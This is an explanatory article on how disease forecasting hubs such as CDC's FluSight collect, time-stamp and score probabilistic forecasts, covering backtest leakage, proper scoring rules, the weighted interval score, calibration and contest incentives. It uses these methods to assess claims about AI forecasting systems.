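# Testing AI forecasting claims with the methods of forecasting hubs

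## What a forecasting hub does

A forecasting hub collects forecasts of the same quantities from many teams, in one format and by fixed deadlines, and scores them together once the outcomes are known. Epidemiologists built the best-known hubs, first for influenza and then for COVID-19, and health agencies in the United States and Europe use them to follow respiratory diseases. Bracher and Funk (2026) observe in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* that hubs have recently become a popular test case for AI-driven modelling because their task is easy to understand and their leaderboards are public.

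Suppose a company claims that its system predicts well and presents twelve past events that the system got right. The company picked the events, knew how each had turned out, and decided which version of the system to show. It may have looked at forty events before choosing those twelve. Even if nobody was dishonest, the list could be worthless as a guide to whether the system will get the next event right. A forecasting hub doesn't leave these choices to the forecaster. The organisers set the questions, every team answers the same ones, and the answers go on public record before anyone can know which are right.

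### One week's forecast, from target to score

FluSight, the influenza hub of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), runs a round every week from November to May. The round of Wednesday 10 December 2025 went roughly as follows.

The organisers publish the target in advance. This is the exact quantity to forecast, with its place, date and the source of the true value. FluSight's main target is the number of people admitted to hospital with laboratory-confirmed influenza in a week that runs from Sunday to Saturday. Teams forecast it for the whole country, the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026*, which sets the rules for the season, also specifies the dataset that provides the true values, a weekly file of data that hospitals must report. A forecast of "a bad flu season" would be hard to prove wrong, because the forecaster could choose afterwards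 among several meanings of "bad".

For a hub, a forecast is an unconditional, quantitative prediction of data that will appear later, such as "a 90% chance of between 4 and 21 admissions in Alaska next week". *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from a scenario projection, which holds only under stated assumptions, such as half of all adults taking a vaccine. If those assumptions fail, the projection is hard to judge right or wrong.

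On Wednesday, 10 December, CDC released provisional admissions data up to the previous Saturday, 6 December. Fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported in 31 of the 52 states and other jurisdictions, according to CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025). The agency encourages teams to allow for the uncertainty in early values.

Each team then forecast several weeks at once. A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it looks. FluSight counts the horizon in weeks from a reference date, the Saturday after the deadline, which in this round was 13 December. Horizon 0 was the week ending that day, horizon 1 the week ending 20 December, and horizon 3 the week ending 3 January. The horizon 0 forecast is a nowcast, an estimate of the present made from incomplete data, because by Wednesday the week is half over but no count for it exists.

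FluSight asks teams for quantiles because a single number per week wouldn't show how sure a team is. A quantile is a value paired with the probability that the outcome will fall at or below it. If a team's 0.3 quantile for Alaska is 8, the team sees a 30% chance of 8 admissions or fewer. The 0.5 quantile is the median. Any two quantiles enclose a prediction interval, so a team with a 0.05 quantile of 4 and a 0.95 quantile of 21 has stated a 90% interval from 4 to 21. FluSight's format has 23 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99, for every place and horizon. *Evaluating Performance of Near-Term Influenza Forecasters Across Consecutive Seasons* (Nagraj, Williams and Turner, 2023) lists them all.

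The Alaskan 8 is a real entry, from a file that one team submitted in April 2024. CDC's guide to the file format uses it as an example:

| Column | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| reference_date | 2024-04-06 | the Saturday that ends the week of the deadline |
| target | wk inc flu hosp | new influenza admissions in one week |
| horizon | -1 | the week before the reference week |
| target_end_date | 2024-03-30 | the last day of the week in question |
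| location | 02 | Alaska |
| output_type | quantile | the kind of prediction |
| output_type_id | 0.3 | the quantile level |
| value | 8 | the forecast number of admissions |

The whole file has 5,865 such rows: 51 places, times five horizons, times 23 quantiles.

The deadline is 11 pm Eastern time on Wednesday, and FluSight leaves late files out of its combined forecast. A team sends its file to a public repository on GitHub, a website for sharing code and data, where software checks that the file fits the hub's settings. Kerr, Borchering and colleagues (2025) explain in *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* that the hubs they support keep plain files in such a repository because the version-control system time-stamps each one and leaves an audit trail. Without the time stamp, a hub would differ little from the company's list of twelve. Cramer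 and colleagues describe their hub as a public, independent registration system for forecasts, because outsiders can verify exactly when each one became public.

The organisers add two forecasts of their own, a baseline and an ensemble. The baseline is a simple forecast that a useful model must beat. FluSight's baseline repeats the last observed value, so a state with 200 admissions last week gets a central forecast of 200 for the coming weeks. The ensemble combines many forecasts into one. One of the COVID-19 hub's ensembles takes the median of all the teams' values at each quantile level, so if three teams give 180, 210 and 300 for the same quantile, the ensemble's value is 210.

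In the round of 10 December, 38 forecasts from 30 groups were eligible for the FluSight ensemble. The groups included university laboratories, California's health department and a team from Google. For the week ending 27 December, CDC published an ensemble range of 5,400 to 26,800 admissions nationally. A forecaster has to state that much uncertainty if it exists, even though a nearly fivefold range may look weak for a forecast a little over two weeks ahead.

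The first count for the target week arrives with a later Wednesday release, and hospitals may keep correcting it as late reports come in and staff reclassify cases. Evaluators therefore score forecasts against later, more settled values. Nagraj and colleagues, for example, scored forecasts from two winters against the data as they stood in July 2023. A scoring rule, usually the weighted interval score, turns each set of quantiles and the observed count into one number. The weighted interval score favours narrow intervals that still contain the outcome. The leaderboard shows scores averaged over places and weeks, often relative to the baseline's score. Outsiders can repeat the exercise, and CDC has a tutorial on downloading and scoring the archive.

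FluSight teams don't have to forecast every place or every week, so a team could submit forecasts only for the places and weeks where it expects to do well. Evaluators have to guard against this themselves. Nagraj and colleagues kept only forecasters who covered at least 25 places in a week and at least 60% of the season's weeks.

### Prospective tests and backtests

FluSight's value depends on the organisers locking the forecasts before the outcomes exist, which makes it a prospective test. On 10 December, nobody could look up the admissions for the week ending 27 December. In a backtest, a system "forecasts" events whose outcomes the tester already knows. For example, a developer might run a new model in the summer of 2026 on data from the previous winter and compare its output with the forecasts that the hub collected at the time.

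Backtests are quick, and forecasting models would be hard to develop without them. They are much weaker as evidence for a claim, partly because of leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. A language model that "forecasts" an election may have been trained on text that reports the result. Data revisions cause a less obvious kind of leakage. Suppose a state reported 100 admissions on 10 December and later corrected the figure to 150. The teams in the hub had to start from 100, but a model run the next summer on the corrected file starts from 150 and will look better because of a correction it would not have in real use.

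A retrospective test should give the model the right data vintage, meaning the dataset as it stood on the day of the forecast. Archives keep old vintages for this purpose, but Bracher and Funk report that retrospective studies built on hub archives "regularly fail" to reconstruct what the teams could see. They argue that comparisons between a new method and a hub should preferably be prospective. Economic forecasters have the same problem because agencies revise statistics after first releasing them.

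Using the correct data vintages does not prevent hindsight bias, which enters when people who know the outcome choose the questions, methods or judgments. For example, a developer might test thirty versions of a flu model on the winter of 2024-25, giving each only the data available at the time, and publish the best score. That score would still be too flattering, because the developer used that winter's outcome to pick the version, and a different version might have done best in another winter. The company with its twelve events made a cruder form of the same mistake.

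Even in a hub, a developer could enter several models and advertise only the one that scored best, because hubs accept more than one model per team. But the losing entries stay in the public archive, where anyone can count them.

### The target, the forecast and the model

Before the outcomes occur, a tester can fix the target, the forecast, and the model that produces it. Most hubs fix the target and the forecast but let forecasters change their models.

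Forecasting hubs have let teams choose their own methods from the start. In CDC's first influenza contest, in 2013-14, a team could change its method partway through as long as it sent in a description of the change (Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues, 2016, *Results from the centers for disease control and prevention’s predict the 2013–2014*). The US COVID-19 hub put no restrictions on the information or code behind a forecast and stored no model code. FluSight teams also use whatever methods they choose and describe them in a short accompanying file. When Nagraj and colleagues compared forecasters across two seasons, they had to check the history of these descriptions to see whether models with the same name still used the same method.

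A forecasting hub allows teams to fix bugs, change data sources and override their models by hand during a season. A team's score for the season therefore measures its whole operation, including the people and their repairs, rather than a single unchanged model.

Whether that is a defect depends on who will use the results. A health department choosing whose forecasts to read next winter probably wants the whole operation tested, because it will rely on the whole operation. The same leaderboard is much less informative for a customer who buys one version of a system and runs it without its developers' help. A test for that customer would also have to freeze the code, as some earthquake forecasting tests do. An AI developer that enters a hub and then sells "the model that topped the leaderboard" should say which model it means and how often the model changed during the season.

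### From a prize contest to shared software

In November 2013, CDC announced its Predict the Influenza Season Challenge, which was closer to a prize competition than to a modern hub. It called for nine forecasts, one every two weeks, of when the flu season would start and peak, how high the peak would be, and how long the season would last. Contestants had to use some form of digital data, such as Twitter posts or internet searches. Three judges scored the entries out of 100, with 65 points for accuracy, timeliness and reliability, 25 for the strength of the methodology, and 10 for geographic scope. Regional forecasts earned bonus points, and the prize for the winner was $75,000. Fifteen individuals or teams entered at least one forecast, and nine teams met all the requirements.

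A formula soon replaced the judges' discretion. In the 2015-16 challenge, teams submitted probabilities every week, and evaluators graded them with a modified logarithmic score, according to *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*. They also compared an ensemble average of the teams' forecasts with predictions from historical trends. Until 2019-20, teams forecast influenza-like illness, which CDC tracks through the share of doctor visits that involve such symptoms. Since 2021-22, they have forecast hospital admissions (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*).

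Other groups organised collaborative modelling efforts for dengue, chikungunya and Ebola. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) describes an early Ebola challenge that used a simulated epidemic. The organisers generated the outbreak with a detailed computer model, then added realistic noise to the data, which they called the "fog of war". A simulated epidemic is useful for testing because contestants cannot look up how it ended. But success shows skill at predicting the simulator, and real outbreaks may behave differently.

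During the COVID-19 pandemic, these contests became something like a public service. Early on, many groups published forecasts with different targets and measures of success, and officials had no good way to compare them. A laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub with the CDC in April 2020. For the first month, its staff downloaded whatever forecasts they could find online and converted them by hand into one format. From May, the teams had to put their own forecasts into that format. In the flu contest, teams had given a probability for each of a set of ranges, called bins. The hub used medians and intervals instead, a change that *Mixture distributions for probabilistic forecasts of disease outbreaks* (2023) describes. By May 2022, the hub held over 92 million individual predictions from 110 models, and organisers in Europe had set up their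 own hub.

Every new hub still had to build its own tools. In 2022 a consortium of researchers and software developers began work on the hubverse, a free set of file standards and tools for checking, combining, scoring and displaying forecasts. FluSight adopted it in 2023-24, and by October 2025 nearly two dozen hubs used it. Participation in FluSight has also grown. In the round of 11 November 2026, 36 groups contributed 46 forecasts, according to CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026).

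Nothing in the software is specific to disease, and Kerr and colleagues expect other fields to find it useful. Two of their plans bear on claims about AI. They want to package some standard models so that a hub can run them itself on data its administrators supply, which could allow the hub to fix the model as well as the target and the forecast. They also want to create "benchmark hubs", archives where machine-learning researchers can test new methods against old forecasts. Such a test would be a backtest, so the archive would need to preserve the data as they stood each Wednesday as well as the teams' forecasts.

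## How probabilistic forecasts are scored

A scoring rule turns each of a hub's locked forecasts into a number once the outcome is known. The choice of rule can determine which forecaster wins. A bad rule also rewards forecasters for reporting something other than what they believe, so even a well-run prospective test measures the wrong thing.

### Yes-or-no questions

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

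The Brier score is proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports q has an expected Brier score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q = p. The second term is the uncertainty of the event itself. If the forecaster believes 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.30 for reporting 100%, and 0.25 for reporting 50%. The score is strictly proper because any report other than the forecaster's actual belief has a worse expected score.

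The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't, and values closer to zero are better. This score is strictly proper too, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If an event doesn't happen, forecasts of 99% and 99.9% get nearly the same Brier score, 0.98 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecast of 100% scores minus infinity, and so does any average that includes it.

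FluSight once dealt with this by cutting off the logarithmic score at −10. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the cut-off makes the score improper. A forecaster who believes an outcome has a one-in-100,000 chance loses nothing by calling it impossible, because the honest forecast would also score −10.

Two proper scores can still favour different forecasters, because propriety only guarantees that a perfect forecast scores best. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) shows this with GPT-OSS-120b, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers trained copies of it to forecast, using five different proper scores as the reward and keeping the data and the amount of training the same. The copies trained on the Brier and logarithmic scores each achieved the best result on the score used to train them. A developer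 who picks the score after seeing the results can therefore choose one that makes their model look good, even if they only use proper scores.

A Brier score is also hard to interpret without the base rate, which is how often such events happen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a forecaster who always states the correct base rate b has an expected score of b(1 − b). If 5% of the questions in a test resolve as "yes", answering 5% to every question gives a score of 0.0475. A company that advertised a Brier score of 0.05 on that test would have done slightly worse than this constant answer. Some benchmarks adjust scores for question difficulty.

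*Pitfalls* warns that scoring rules are no longer strictly proper when the recorded outcomes contain errors. Suppose a dataset records 10% of its outcomes the wrong way round. An event with a true probability of 95% is then recorded as a "yes" only 86% of the time, so a forecaster who knows about the errors would score best on average by forecasting 86%. This is one more reason for a hub to name its source of truth in advance.

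### Accuracy, near misses and percentage error

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%. It is easy to understand but ignores how confident the forecaster was, so 51% and 99% count as the same answer. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduces the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, gives an example of two forecasters whose expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.4. Forecasts of 60% and 100% would earn those scores if the true probability were 60%. Both forecasters would have the same accuracy, because each would be right 60% of the time. *Pitfalls* accepts accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure.

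FluSight made a subtler mistake with a variant of the logarithmic score that it used until 2018-19. The variant also counted the probability that a team gave to bins close to the right one. FluSight wanted to credit forecasts that were near enough for practical purposes, but the rule rewarded teams for reporting more certainty than they had. Suppose a team believes that three neighbouring bins have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and the score counts the right bin and the one on either side of it. If the team puts 100% on the middle bin, it gets a perfect score whichever of the three occurs. If it reports its real belief, it gets a perfect score only half the time.

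Percentage error has a similar flaw when a forecast is a single number, called a point forecast. It divides the size of the miss by the true value. Suppose a hospital expects 50, 100 or 200 admissions, each equally likely. A forecast of 100 has an average error of 50%, but a forecast of 50 averages about 42%. The lowest of the three numbers scores best because the error is capped at 100% for forecasts that are too low, but not for those that are too high. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) finds that the measure tends to support "severe underforecasts", although businesses commonly use it. It was also common in influenza forecasting, according to *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018).

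A reasonable score can still give a misleading result if forecasters don't know in advance which score will be used. Squared error rewards a forecast of the mean, and absolute error rewards a forecast of the median. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* describes a comparison in which a statistical model scored worse than a naive method on absolute error and absolute percentage error. The model's point forecasts were means, which are the right forecast only under squared error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* concludes that organisers must either announce the score beforehand or name the quantity they want, such as the median, and use a score that suits it.

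### The weighted interval score

Most epidemic hubs ask for quantiles of a count. A logarithmic score cannot be calculated from quantiles alone, so these hubs use the weighted interval score (WIS) instead. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of wastewater data in disease forecasting, calls WIS the de facto standard in the field.

Its building block is the interval score, which rates a single prediction interval. Let l and u be the lower and upper ends of the interval, and let α be the probability that it leaves out, so that α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. If the outcome is y, then

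interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval).

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 50% interval from 40 to 60 and an outcome of 30. The score is the width of 20 plus 4 times the miss of 10, which is 60.

The factor 2/α, which is 20 for a 90% interval, makes the score proper. If a team raises the upper end by one admission, it adds one point to its score every week and removes 20 points in any week when the outcome lies above the interval. Raising the upper end therefore lowers the team's expected score as long as it expects such weeks more than one time in 20. The team does best by placing the upper end where it sees a 5% chance of a higher outcome, which is where the upper end of a 90% interval belongs.

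The WIS combines the intervals with the median, m. For K intervals,

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × interval score] ÷ (K + ½).

The US COVID-19 hub used 11 intervals, which together with the median make up its 23 quantiles. The weighted interval score (WIS) is in the same units as the forecast, such as deaths or admissions, and lower is better. For a forecast that gives only a median, the WIS is the absolute error.

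For example, a model and a baseline might both forecast a median of 100 admissions. The model's 50% interval runs from 80 to 120 and its 90% interval from 50 to 170. The baseline's intervals are wider, from 70 to 130 and from 20 to 220. The table shows the calculation for an ordinary week with 110 admissions and a surge with 190.

| | Model, 110 | Baseline, 110 | Model, 190 | Baseline, 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
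| ½ × distance from the median | 5 | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| 50% interval: 0.25 × interval score | 0.25 × 40 = 10 | 0.25 × 60 = 15 | 0.25 × (40 + 4 × 70) = 80 | 0.25 × (60 + 4 × 60) = 75 |
| 90% interval: 0.05 × interval score | 0.05 × 120 = 6 | 0.05 × 200 = 10 | 0.05 × (120 + 20 × 20) = 26 | 0.05 × 200 = 10 |
| Sum | 21 | 30 | 151 | 130 |
| WIS (sum ÷ 2.5) | 8.4 | 12 | 60.4 | 52 |

The model scores 3.6 points better than the other forecast in an ordinary week and 8.4 points worse in a surge week. If half the weeks are surges, the model's average score is worse, at 34.4 compared with 32. The two forecasts tie when surges make up 30% of weeks, and the model scores better when surges are less frequent than that.

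The model gave a 5% chance to values above 170. If surges above that level came in one week out of ten, the model would be overconfident but would still beat the baseline, with an average weighted interval score (WIS) of 13.6 against 16, where lower is better. A good average WIS therefore doesn't prove that a model's stated uncertainty is right.

The WIS is closely related to the Brier score. Whether the count will be at or below a given threshold, such as 50 or 51 admissions, is a yes-or-no question, so the forecast's probability for it can be given a Brier score. Adding up these scores over all possible thresholds gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which the WIS approximates.

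Scoring a forecast at a single threshold can hide errors that summing over all thresholds exposes. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested language models of varying ability with yes-or-no and numerical questions about the same simulated worlds. On the yes-or-no questions, more capable models forecast better (a correlation of 0.45 across 27 models). On the matching numerical questions, scored by the CRPS, the correlation reversed to −0.42 at long horizons. The question format did not cause the reversal, since the more capable models again scored better when the researchers turned the numerical forecasts into probabilities for a single threshold and applied the Brier score. Their errors were in the upper tail, the part of the forecast that covers unusually high values. A buyer who cares about extreme values would therefore learn little from a benchmark with only yes-or-no questions.

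The WIS and the logarithmic score can also rank forecasts differently when the forecasts miss by a wide margin. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a wide spread, while forecast G has a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. F has the better logarithmic score (−9.37 against −9.69) because it gave slightly more probability to 190, but G has the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9) because most of its quantiles were closer to 190.

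Which score is right depends on the use. Bracher and colleagues suggest that G would have been more useful for planning hospital beds, since its pessimistic scenario called for 128 beds and F's for 118. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) also uses the example of hospital beds, but suggests that the logarithmic score may be prudent there because a planner might rather be too cautious than too confident. The arguments are compatible, but an organiser has to choose which to follow before seeing the results.

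### Calibration and coverage

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecast probabilities imply. It should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. For intervals, the usual check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. A team's 50% intervals should contain about half the outcomes, and its 95% intervals about 95%. If far fewer fall inside, the team is overconfident.

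Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) notes that always predicting the base rate can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A second forecaster says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest. If it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, this forecaster is also calibrated but scores 0.09. Rounding the second forecaster's predictions to 100% and 0% would make them badly calibrated, but they would score 0.10 and still be far more useful than a constant 50%.

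Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is. Bosse and colleagues summarise the usual aim as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. A proper score combines sharpness and calibration in one number.

A team could achieve perfect coverage without any forecasting skill. In nine weeks out of ten, it could forecast between zero and ten million admissions in Alaska, and in the tenth it could forecast between eight and nine million, which would be certain to miss. Its 90% intervals would then contain the outcome exactly 90% of the time. The interval score would penalize both the very wide intervals and the large miss, but coverage doesn't measure the width of intervals or the size of misses. *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles* states that coverage is not a proper score. A team could also reach the right coverage by accident, if very wide intervals in quiet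 weeks made up for misses during surges.

In the US COVID-19 hub, some models with better interval coverage had worse scores. In Cramer and colleagues' evaluation of death forecasts, the 95% intervals of epiforecasts-ensemble1 contained 87% of the outcomes, while those of USC-SI_kJalpha contained 52%. But epiforecasts-ensemble1 had the worse weighted interval score (WIS), for which lower is better. After an adjustment for the different forecasts each model had submitted, its WIS was 3.17 times the baseline's, compared with 0.75 times for USC-SI_kJalpha.

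USC-SI_kJalpha was the better forecaster overall, but a hospital that treated the top of its 95% interval as a worst case would have been underprepared. An evaluation should therefore report coverage alongside the score. For yes-or-no questions, *Pitfalls* recommends reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration.

### Relative WIS

Missing forecasts make plain averages misleading. *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, a study of combined COVID-19 forecasts, notes that WIS values tend to be lower when there is little disease. A team that forecasts mainly in such periods will therefore have a low average without special skill.

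Hubs correct for differences in which targets models forecast by comparing the models in pairs. For each pair, the evaluator takes only the targets that both models forecast and divides one model's average WIS by the other's. The evaluator then takes the geometric mean of each model's ratios and divides it by the baseline's geometric mean to get the model's relative WIS. A relative WIS of 0.8 means roughly 20% less error than the baseline.

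Suppose a season has equal numbers of quiet weeks and surge weeks, and model A skips the surges.

| | Average WIS, quiet weeks | Average WIS, surge weeks | Plain average | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | no forecasts | 12 | 1.2 |
| Model B | 8 | 80 | 44 | 0.8 |
| Baseline | 10 | 100 | 55 | 1 |

Model A has by far the best plain average, although it did worse than the baseline in the weeks it forecast. On shared weeks, its ratio is 12/10 = 1.2 against the baseline and 12/8 = 1.5 against model B. The geometric mean of these ratios and its ratio of 1 with itself is 1.216. The baseline's ratios are 10/12 against A, 55/44 against B and 1 with itself, and their geometric mean is 1.014. Dividing 1.216 by 1.014 gives 1.2.

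The tournament can't show how model A would have done in the surges, so evaluators still need to set a minimum level of participation. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) required teams to submit at least 75% of the forecasts requested for states and territories.

Some researchers use the term "relative WIS" more loosely, so its meaning needs checking in each paper. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* defines it as the plain ratio of two models' average scores over the same period, without a tournament between models. The two definitions agree when every model makes every forecast, but can differ when forecasts are missing.

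### Large states and small states

The weighted interval score (WIS) is measured in admissions or deaths, so a 10% error adds far more to the score in California than in Vermont. Large places and peak weeks can therefore dominate an average. Cramer and colleagues left national forecasts out of their averages for this reason.

Another solution is to take logarithms of the forecasts and the outcomes before computing the WIS. Mathis and colleagues first added one to every count, since zero has no logarithm. On this scale, forecasting 200 when 100 people are admitted is penalized about as much as forecasting 20,000 when 10,000 are admitted. The score stays proper because the logarithm keeps values in the same order, so the logarithm of a forecaster's honest median, for example, is still their honest median on the new scale.

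A model can beat the baseline on one scale and lose to it on the other. In the 2022-23 influenza season, the model JHU_IDD-CovidSP had a relative WIS of 1.88 on the ordinary scale, far worse than the baseline, and 0.82 on the logarithmic scale, clearly better. Its 50% intervals contained 48% of outcomes, so it wasn't wildly overconfident in general. It probably made some very large errors when counts were high and did well elsewhere. CEPH-Rtrend_fluH was better than the baseline on the ordinary scale (0.84) and worse on the logarithmic scale (1.07). The top five models were the same on both scales.

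The ordinary scale suits a hospital planning its beds, because it needs to know the number of patients. The logarithmic scale suits someone who wants to know how well a model predicts growth in places of every size. Researchers can report scores on both, as *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* does. A developer who reports only one should have chosen it before the season began.

### The forecaster's dilemma

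Judging forecasters only on disasters rewards those who always predict one, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. People nevertheless tend to examine forecasts after something terrible has happened, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* discusses two examples. An earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy killed 309 people in 2009, and a court later convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after a trial over the failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. After the financial crisis of 2007-08, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it.

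Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year, and evaluators score the forecast only in years when it happens. If the forecaster gives it probability q, the Brier score in those years is (1 − q)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q is 100%. Selecting cases by their outcome makes the evaluation improper, even though the Brier score itself is proper.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simulation of 10,000 cases. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and a larger amount of random noise. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part. An "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes. An "extremist" also knew the predictable part but shifted every forecast up by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome. The table gives their average scores, where lower is better.

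| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, only the highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist forecaster scores by far the worst over all cases, but it scores better than even the perfect forecaster when only extreme outcomes are counted. This effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the predictable part of the outcome large enough, the perfect forecaster also scored better on the extreme cases.

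The last column shows one remedy, the threshold-weighted CRPS, which adds up Brier scores only for high thresholds, such as the level that 5% of outcomes exceed. It scores every case, including those without extreme outcomes, so it penalizes the extremist for each false alarm. The score remains proper, but it barely distinguishes the perfect forecaster from the unconditional one. In one set of simulations, tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score were better at detecting the correct forecast.

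A simpler remedy is to select cases by forecast rather than by outcome. An evaluator can take every week in which a model gave at least a 20% chance of a surge and count how many surges followed. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop manager who does the opposite. When the strawberries sell out by midday, the manager asks whether the forecast had predicted such high demand. Even a calibrated forecast will look too low on those days, because the manager has picked days when demand was unusually high.

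Health officials most want to know when an epidemic wave will start or peak. Cramer and colleagues agree that performance at these turning points matters, but they warn that evaluating models only at turning points may reward those that regularly predict extreme changes that never come. A company's list of crises that its system predicted has the same weakness unless the company also lists the system's false alarms.

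### Prizes for first place

A proper score encourages honesty if forecasters want the best expected score. In a contest with one prize, they want to finish first, and a dishonest forecast can improve their chances. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and two forecasters. One believes that the event has an 80% chance, and her rival reports 90%. If she honestly reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, her expected Brier score is worse, but she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

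Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, to predict the results of a US college basketball tournament. He built one model of the games and another of what the other contestants were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. This was a sensible way to compete, but it meant that his entry was not simply his best estimate of the results.

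Titles and publicity can create the same problem as cash prizes. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster", which gave participants a reason to care about rank. A developer who hopes to advertise first place on a leaderboard has the same incentive. When there are few events, luck strongly affects the ranking, and a bold entry may be the best way to exploit it.

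Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without any element of chance can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With two forecasters and scores from 0 to 1, each one's chance of winning is one half plus half of their lead over the other. Under this lottery, the forecaster in the example who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if she exaggerates to 95%.

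A lottery over a single event is close to a coin toss, so Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of events grows, the probability that the most accurate forecaster wins the prize approaches 1. Honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if learning about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's view of the others. This condition is unrealistic for influenza in neighbouring states, where a bad week in one state often means a bad week in its neighbours.

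Organisers could also pay every forecaster according to a proper score, which removes the reason to gamble. Few do because, as Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge, a single large prize attracts more attention and is cheaper to administer than many small payments.

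## What disease forecasting hubs found about submitted models

Professional modelling teams have often been less accurate than a baseline forecast that next week will be like this week. In five large evaluations of US hubs, covering 2020 to 2024, the share of models that beat this baseline ranged from about a quarter to about two-thirds. The hubs' own ensembles usually ranked near the top.

### How hubs build the baseline and the ensemble

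A baseline needs intervals as well as a central value. FluSight's baseline uses the last reported count as its median and bases its intervals on past week-to-week changes, as Mathis and colleagues describe. Suppose a state has reported 100, 110, 130, 120 and 150 admissions in successive weeks, so the changes are +10, +20, −10 and +30. FluSight both adds each change to the latest count and subtracts it, which gives eight values between 120 and 180, centred on 150. It smooths these into a distribution, cuts off anything below zero and reads off the quantiles. The US COVID-19 hub built its baseline in much the same way.

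This baseline cannot predict a rise or a fall. But its intervals are based on every earlier jump, so they are wide after a turbulent period, which greatly improves its performance.

The ensemble gives every model the same weight and takes the median of the teams' values at each quantile level. The COVID-19 hub used the mean for its first weeks in the summer of 2020 and switched to the median in late July. The median protects against a single extreme value. If five teams put their 0.975 quantile at 180, 200, 210, 240 and 9,000 deaths, the mean is 1,966 and the median is 210.

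### COVID-19 deaths in the United States

Cramer and colleagues scored forecasts of weekly deaths in 55 locations, made over 79 weeks from late April 2020 to late October 2021. Their main averages include only the 50 states. To qualify, a model had to cover at least 25 places and 60% of the weeks. A group with several versions of one model had to name in advance the version that would count, so it could not choose the best one afterwards.

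The researchers compared 27 models with the baseline, and 18 had a better relative weighted interval score (WIS). Those 18 included the hub's ensemble, so 17 of the 26 models from outside teams beat the baseline. The ensemble ranked first, with a relative WIS of 0.61, which means its error was 39% lower than the baseline's.

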